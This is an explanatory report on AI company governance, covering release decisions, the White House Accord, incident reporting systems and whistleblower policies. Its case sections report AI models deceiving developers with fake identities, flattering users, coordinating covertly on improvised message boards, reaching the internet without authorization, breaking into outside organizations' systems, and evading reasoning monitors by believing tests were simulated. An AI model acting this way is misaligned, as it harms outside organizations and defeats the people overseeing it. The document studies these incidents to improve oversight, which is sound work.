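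In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, asked its AI ethics board about a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's executives overruled the board and announced that the company would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

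The board had no veto, but its members' reputations gave them some power. Resignation is an unreliable tool because it works only once and leaves the company without its critics. It also depends on members being free to say publicly why they left, and few employees of a secretive AI company have that freedom.

OpenAI described a less dramatic case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its scores were good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later called the launch the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

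Some people in this case had the right instinct but no measurement to support it, and the decision-makers trusted the measurements they had. Nobody ignored a committee's veto. Review bodies should ask testers for their opinions separately from the scores, and should have to write down why they disagree with a tester before approving a launch.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model did badly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping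 Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

This is the clearest public example of a company's own tests stopping a major release. It came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt to make the technology sound powerful, but that is less likely because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

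Much less is known about who made the decision. Jackson attributes the reasons to Jain and the decision to the company, and names no committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the leadership makes the final decision on a deployment. Altman publicly supported this kind of restraint the next day, saying on CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

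If Jain's team and the chief executive agreed, the case shows that OpenAI's tests can find a problem and that its leaders will sometimes act on it despite the drawbacks. It does not show what happens in the harder situation, when the safety staff want to stop and the chief executive wants to launch. OpenAI could make the case more informative by publishing what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether the board's committee took part.

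It is also unclear which rule the model broke. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A tendency to deceive is more a matter of behavior than capability, and the framework deals with such tendencies mostly through the safeguards it requires for highly capable models. OpenAI may have found GPT-6.1 Astra's safeguards inadequate under those rules, or applied a separate standard for alignment. Without knowing which standard OpenAI applied, outsiders cannot predict whether it would stop the next model.

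On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. The results are a reason for caution, because the process that stopped GPT-6 Astra's successor had let GPT-6 Astra through. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

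After cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it tried to fix the problems. This is reasonable, since researchers need the model to study its failures. But internal models had already attacked outside organizations in several incidents, so the conditions for internal use mattered as much as the decision to cancel the launch.

Jackson approves of the decision but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it. The company has a strong financial incentive to have the best model on the market, and a careful decision by OpenAI does not restrain its competitors. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A commenter on the article replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. That describes the law in most places, but it is not much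 of a reason to keep the law that way. A better objection is that governments would need staff who understood the models as well as Jain's team does, and a regulator without them would mostly approve whatever the company had decided.

### Companies can rewrite their own rules

A company can change the framework that its review body applies. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

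Anthropic argues against pausing alone because the least careful companies would then set the pace. The argument is serious, but every company can make it about the others. A promise that depends on competitors' behavior will also tend to lapse when competition is strongest, which is when companies face the most pressure to cut corners.

Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks, because otherwise they would have to keep weaker rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing Preparedness Framework. The following month, it said it was working on a framework for safety documentation in training.

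Companies also interpret their own rules. The 2025 Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had such capabilities, it held back many workloads, but within eleven days some training and testing met its new security requirements and could go ahead. That is consistent with the framework if the new requirements, which OpenAI both wrote and judged to be sufficient, counted as a Critical standard.

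The Frontier Governance Framework has a more formal procedure for changes. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents important updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval. It publishes the changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them.

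A company could let executives tighten a rule at once but require a vote of the board committee and 30 days' public notice before they loosen one. This would prevent executives from relaxing a rule in the same week that a model failed to meet it. It would not stop a determined company, and people would disagree about whether some changes made a rule stricter or looser.

### The White House Accord

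On September 29, 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments that closely resemble the layers in Schuett's scheme and add an outside auditor.

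The accord gave no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the first ones, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Commitment in September | First steps agreed in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
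| | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of these | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

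The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which models from several of the companies had done during tests. The commitments cover training as well as deployment, so they apply to internal models that a rule about product launches would miss.

The main criticism of the accord is that it states no consequences for companies that ignore it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates said that this is different from being enforceable. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only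 legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

Companies can also easily meet the December deadlines without changing much. A company can form a three-person team and sign a contract with an auditor by December 31, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on boards is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committees meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the published steps would give a committee the power to stop a launch.

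The administration's case for a voluntary approach rests mainly on growth and competition with China. Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the race with China had no second place. He also said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

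Other arguments for starting this way are better than the president's. Companies can set up an audit team in three months, while a law might take years and could lock in today's tests. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The text also leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law later, when lawmakers would have some experience of which controls worked.

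The accord will probably change most at the companies that had the least internal oversight. OpenAI already had a board committee and an internal review group, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI as of June. A real team there by December 31 would be an improvement, even without a penalty for failing to create one. To judge whether a team is real, the task force could ask each company who leads its safety team, whom that person reports to, and whether that person can delay a launch.

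## Reporting incidents and near misses

A review body examines planned work and upcoming launches. It learns of anything that goes wrong in between only if somebody reports it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, but the people who needed to know did not hear about them or understand what they meant. At Anthropic, nobody had read the records that contained the evidence.

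### From the first report to the correction

Staff need a short list of events that they must report, because people disagree about what counts as an incident. For AI research, the list could be:

- a model or agent reached a system, network or account outside its limits, or tried to
- someone released, or nearly released, a model or result that had not passed review
- a model showed a dangerous ability that its reviewers had not expected
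- a safeguard failed, or someone switched it off without approval
- a person outside the project suffered harm or complained of it

Near misses belong on the list of events to report because the same weakness may cause harm next time, and people usually find it easier to talk about an event that hurt nobody. Staff should also be free to report anything else that worries them.

The form should take no more than ten minutes to complete. The reporter writes down what happened and when, whether it is still going on, what they have done about it and what they don't know. They shouldn't have to explain the cause or judge the severity, since people who are unsure of either may delay reporting.

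A named person should acknowledge the report within one working day and say who is handling it. Urgent reports need a phone number that somebody answers at night. Alerts from automated monitors should go to the same office as staff reports, so one person can connect an alert with something a colleague saw the week before.

A safety officer from outside the research group then rates the severity. This sample scale has four levels:

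| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | A safeguard worked, or the weakness could do little harm | An agent tries a blocked website and gives up | Fix within 30 days |
| 2. Moderate | A model or person crossed a limit, but the effects could not spread beyond the project | An agent on an isolated machine uses a password nobody gave it | Stop the job that day and explain the cause within two weeks |
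| 3. Serious | The event could have done serious harm outside the project | An agent gets internet access it should not have | Stop related work at once and tell the head of the review body within an hour |
| 4. Critical | Harm outside the institution has happened, or nobody can rule it out | An agent enters another organization's systems | Do the same as for level 3, tell the institution's leaders and lawyers within an hour, and tell the affected organization within a day |

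The officer should rate a near miss by what could plausibly have happened. If two levels seem possible, the higher one applies until a second person agrees to lower it.

Staff should contain an incident before investigating it. Whoever finds the problem should be allowed to stop the job, and should save the logs before changing anything else. Someone outside the project should decide whether to restart the work, after seeing an explanation of what went wrong.

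The investigator should come from outside the group involved, and should look for earlier signs of the problem and for the same weakness in other projects. Each correction needs an owner, a deadline and a test, so a reminder to be more careful is not enough because nobody can test it.

Finally, the safety office tells the reporter what it found and changed, even if it changed nothing. It also sends a short notice, without names, to other teams that use the same tools.

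### A sample report

Suppose the group with the bug-finding model has agreed to keep it offline until a review. The completed report on a near miss might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Upload began Friday at 5:00 p.m.; student noticed at 5:20 and reported at 5:45 |
| What happened | A scheduled job began to put the model on the group's public page. The upload failed at 31 percent because the account had run out of storage. |
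| Still going on? | No |
| Action by the reporter | Canceled the job and saved the logs |
| Possible harm | Criminals could have used the model to attack hospitals |
| Not known | Whether anyone could download the partial file |
| Acknowledgment | On-call safety officer replied at 5:55 p.m. |
| Severity | 3. Nobody suffered harm, but only a full account prevented the release. |
| Containment | Officer blocked uploads from the group's account at 6:10 p.m. and found no downloads |
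| Investigation | The student had scheduled the job a month earlier. The supervisor told the group to hold the release, but nobody checked for scheduled jobs. The public page accepts model weights without a review number. |
| Correction | Repository manager will require a review number within two weeks; safety office will test this with a dummy file |
| Word back | Officer told the student the result on day 10 and warned other groups that schedule uploads |

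The student who reported the near miss had also scheduled the upload. If the institution punished people for such mistakes, the student would have been safer deleting the job and saying nothing.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. They compared systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their advice is for national policy, so a single institution has to adapt it:

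| Dimension | Options | Suggested choice inside one institution |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with a separate procedure for discipline |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Staff, students, contractors, outside testers and affected outsiders report to a safety office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, on one form |
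| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | All four |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | Required by the institution for listed events and voluntary for others |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous option |
| Action after a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and audit, with disclosure when the law requires it or outsiders are affected |

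The advice on the goals of a reporting system applies most directly to research institutions. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are less likely to report their own mistakes if they could be fined. The conflict is probably worse inside an institution, where the employer that reads the reports also decides who gets promoted.

The industries' ways of collecting reports need more adapting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers. An institute that receives a few dozen reports a year does not need eight systems. It could instead copy MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, which has different forms for different kinds of reporters.

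Even a small system should take reports from many kinds of people. One study in Wei and Heim's review estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. Reports of pesticide harm come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centers, among others. An AI institution should make it easy for testing partners and strangers to contact its safety office.

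Regulatory action transfers least well to an institution, which cannot usefully fine itself. Wei and Heim also leave security incidents outside their main scope, which may suit a national system. Inside an institution, however, handling security incidents in a separate system can keep staff from noticing the connection between a strange network alert and a misbehaving model.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

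In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a national reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, took over receiving the reports. NASA knows about aviation but has no power over pilots' careers. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they have learned.

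The FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licenses for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. Pilots who make a mistake rarely know at first whether the FAA will find out, so the deadline gives them a reason to report right away.

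NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will describe their own errors under these conditions. The number of accidents the program has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The number of reports also does not measure how common a problem is, since people choose whether to file them.

An AI institution can copy both features. Reports could go to a university's research-safety office or, for a small institute, to a partner institute that has no say in the reporter's career. The institution would promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported within ten days, with exceptions for deliberate violations and cover-ups. This promise is weaker than the FAA's because a supervisor can still punish a student with a lukewarm reference, so the safety office should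 keep the reporter's name from the supervisor when it can. People who openly oppose a decision need other protections because their names cannot be kept confidential.

### What hospitals fail to report

In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' incident reports with cases of harm that reviewers had found in the records of Medicare patients. The hospitals' systems had captured only about 14 percent of the cases. Staff had not recognized 62 percent of them as something to report. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but, in these cases, did not. (The figures add up to more than 100 because of rounding.)

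In 2011, Classen and colleagues reported 393 cases of harm at three US hospitals, which they identified by searching 795 patient records in several ways. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

Fear of punishment probably explains some of this underreporting, but the 62 percent figure suggests that confusion about what to report matters more. Immunity from punishment would do little for people who do not realize they have seen an incident, but a list of reportable events and training with realistic examples should help them.

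Lack of feedback also discourages people from reporting. In 2006, Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia, and it was the most common barrier in both groups, named by about 58 percent of the doctors and 62 percent of the nurses. Near misses were among the events that staff were least likely to report. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't prove that feedback would increase reporting, but telling staff what came of their reports takes little effort.

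Wildlife collisions with aircraft are very different from harm in hospitals. A pilot usually notices a bird hitting the aircraft and is rarely to blame, while harm in a hospital can look like part of the patient's illness. AI incidents are probably closer to hospital harm, because an agent getting around a restriction may look like an ordinary software bug or a clever solution. A low number of reports is therefore no evidence of safety, and an institution needs a separate check to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

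### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had a written plan for AI safety incidents before its models broke into Hugging Face. The company's Frontier Governance Framework says the plan covers reports from monitors, employees, users and the press. Under the plan, OpenAI rates an incident's severity, investigates it and may write a retrospective. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

The first known warning came in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately could communicate. The team also saw cases of unauthorized internet access.

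The company's longer technical report describes a second warning. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the message board. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity then caused an outage, and on July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff took the affected system offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, but those leading the response did not know about the message board or realize what the agents' communication meant. Tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

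Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Another alert went off on July 19, and OpenAI began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20, responders linked OpenAI's models to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

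That was two days after the last alert but about eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI's staff and monitors had detected parts of the problem three times before the break-in, so the main failure was in escalation. On the sample scale above, unauthorized internet access is a level 3 event, which would have stopped related work more than six weeks before the attack. The need to escalate is easier to see in hindsight, since agents often behave oddly and usually nothing comes of it. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents cross a clear limit by reaching the internet during a test that was supposed to run without it.

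OpenAI acknowledged that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its safety or security categories. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its safety incident plan, with severity levels that trigger escalation. The protocol will specify which teams must take part and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI is also building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once and to end a test automatically if on-call staff do not respond.

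OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and the next failure may look different.

OpenAI also asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the sighting in May, the decision on June 27 and the response on July 5, the events most likely to explain why the warnings had no effect. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing its handling of the early signs.

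Another case raised doubts about what OpenAI tells the public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised to produce a framework within weeks for disclosing such events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Before an embarrassing incident occurs, an institution should decide what it will disclose, because afterward it will have a reason to set a high threshold for disclosure.

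### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

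Anthropic notified the partner and the three organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The company therefore told the public one week after starting its review, but the earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly supports this criticism, acknowledging that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of test records afterward.

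The July search also missed a break-in from January. Staff found it in August, in a set of records the search had overlooked, while gathering records for an outside review by METR. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident on September 9, after widening its search to roughly 481 million records and finding no others as severe.

By then Anthropic had also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Anthropic was still right to publish in July, since waiting for a full explanation would have kept other companies from checking their own tests. But an early report should label any account of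 the cause as provisional.

Anthropic has since added a real-time monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what is off limits, and to have a monitor that alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds. METR's review has a wider scope than the one OpenAI commissioned. METR can examine records from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

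Institutions will still need human reports even with automated monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident. The model had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to the same conclusion.

### Deadlines in law

When Wei and Heim surveyed the law in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. Most universities fall outside them, but a company's internal system has to work fast enough to meet these deadlines:

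| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

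The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes the last deadline more specific. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under a separate part of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national regulators, generally within 15 days.

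These laws do not cover every event an institution should know about. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, though it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It would not include a near miss like the failed upload. Constantin notes that the EU code has no deadline for an event like the one on the German wiki. The internal list of reportable events should therefore be much broader than the legal one, and a lawyer should check each level 3 or 4 report against the law on the day it arrives.

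The safety office should also record when any member of staff first learned of an event, because a regulator may ask. OpenAI went public two days after the alert on July 19, within the 15-day and 72-hour limits. If the limits had run from late May, OpenAI would have missed both by weeks, although what staff saw in May may not have met the legal definitions.

New York's 72-hour deadline is hard to meet if nobody reads reports on weekends. If an engineer files a report at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours may already have passed, leaving the company nine hours to find out what happened, decide whether the law applies and send its own report.

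## Raising safety concerns without retaliation

An incident report describes something that happened, whereas a concern is often an objection to a decision that may have broken no rule. Suppose a review board approves the release of the bug-finding model if the group blocks certain requests, but the student who trained it believes users will get around the block within a day. The student thinks the board is mistaken, though nothing has gone wrong yet and nobody has hidden anything.

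Institutions find this kind of report harder to handle. A safety office can check whether an agent reached the internet more easily than it can judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Whoever raises the concern may also be questioning the judgment of the person who receives it. And the student has more to fear, because objecting to a release may keep the group from publishing a paper, whereas reporting a failed safeguard helps the group fix it.

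A student who raises a safety concern may fear retaliation, which is adverse treatment of someone for raising a concern or taking part in an investigation. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a supervisor can also stop inviting the student to meetings. Ordinary whistleblower laws may not help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

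### The "Right to Warn" letter

By 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

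In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the dangers they had in mind did not yet break any law. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

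The next month, insiders objected that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such reports. That October it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The policy was three pages long and gave few details of how the company would protect whistleblowers.

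### OpenAI's 2026 policy, step by step

The current version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

OpenAI now separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. People can raise a safety concern without claiming that anyone broke a rule, which addresses the main complaint in the 2024 letter, at least for concerns raised inside the company.

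OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, because judging them takes a lot of context. Someone who feels uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour. Compliance can send questions to an anonymous reporter through the line, and OpenAI states that it cannot use metadata to identify the reporter.

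Compliance then discusses the concern with relevant experts. It may conclude that the right people have made or are making the decision with enough information. Otherwise, it can escalate the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

OpenAI promises much less about the handling of safety concerns than about misconduct:

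| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No time limit |
| Update to the reporter | Within 30 days, except in extenuating circumstances | No time limit, though Compliance will tell an anonymous reporter when the review ends |
| Type of review | Investigation with documents and interviews | Expert review that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
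| What reviewers decide | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided with enough information |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible 30 to 45 days after the case closes, for some types of report | None promised |

The ban on retaliation covers both kinds of report. Retaliation is itself misconduct, so an employee who faces it for raising a safety concern can file a second report about the retaliation, and the time limits apply to that report.

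The boundary between misconduct and safety concerns is also unclear. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. An engineer who learns that a team skipped a required test usually can't tell whether the team did it on purpose. It would be safer to apply the time limits to every report until someone has classified it.

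Institutions have decent reasons to keep the review of safety concerns informal. Investigators look for a culprit, which makes colleagues defensive when they have only made a debatable choice. A company also can't reopen every decision an employee dislikes. OpenAI asks staff to consider whether good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate went into a decision and, if so, to accept that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

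A reviewer who checks only who made a decision and what they knew may let a bad decision stand, because well-informed people can still make bad decisions. The compliance office could at least require a written answer to the objection itself. If a student predicts that users will get around a block in a day, the people who approved the release should have to explain why they expect it to last longer.

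A 30-day limit for answering would be wrong for many safety concerns. If a launch is only days away, the answer could come too late to affect it. The deadline should depend on the decision at issue, so that someone answers before the company takes a step it can't undo. If no one has answered by then, the company should delay the step.

### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and shared its criticisms with the company. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. In its preliminary assessment of the revised policy, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive that any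 leading AI company had published.

AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance. OpenAI's legal team had been heavily involved in the old process, and its job is to protect the company, sometimes against the person making the report. AIWI also welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the new time limits, but it did not mention that the limits apply only to misconduct. On this point, the policy does less for someone worried about a dangerous model than AIWI's assessment suggests.

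AIWI listed several remaining gaps:

- OpenAI does not establish that employees could enforce its promise against retaliation in court, beyond the rights they already have by law.
- It is unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and the executives.
- A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the board's committee.
- Only the appendix for the European Union requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares their identity more widely.
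- OpenAI does not commit to measuring how well the system works or to reporting the results.

The lack of an appeal matters most for safety concerns, because Compliance has so much discretion over whether to escalate them. If Compliance decides that the right people are already dealing with a problem, the Safety and Security Committee may never hear of it. A company could let the reporter send the committee one page after Compliance has closed the case. This would probably add little to the directors' reading, since few employees will want to pursue a concern that far.

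AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't show that an internal report is riskier than an external one, because most people try internal channels first. Even among those who later won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about three-quarters had first tried to resolve the matter inside the company.

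A lawyer's advice is useful before reporting a concern because the reporting route can determine which laws apply. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court decided that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not cover people who report only internally and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An engineer who reports internally first, as the company asks, might lose a protection without knowing it.

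### Other companies, and whether staff trust the channels

Anthropic has also published a policy on noncompliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The noncompliance policy would suit an employee who thinks the company has broken the framework, but it is less clearly suited to one who thinks the framework allows too much. This is a serious limit because the framework's strongest safeguards are now only recommendations, so an employee who wants the company to adopt one unilaterally isn't reporting a violation.

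As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies, according to AIWI. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, argues that these policies contain no trade secrets. They describe procedures and rights, and companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML publish theirs. AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as how many reports were made, how many led to a correction, and what share of the people who made them later left. None of the six AI companies in its comparison publishes such results. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent published some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

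AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and found that a large share did not know about or did not understand their company's internal system for raising concerns. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using them. A former insider reported that the company automatically told managers when someone took its training on whistleblowing, which is likely to deter people from taking it.

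This is weak evidence of how common distrust is, because AIWI gives no percentages and people who already distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to a whistleblower organization. Still, the comments point to a problem a company could easily overlook. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a worse review after objecting to a launch may have trouble showing that the review was retaliation.

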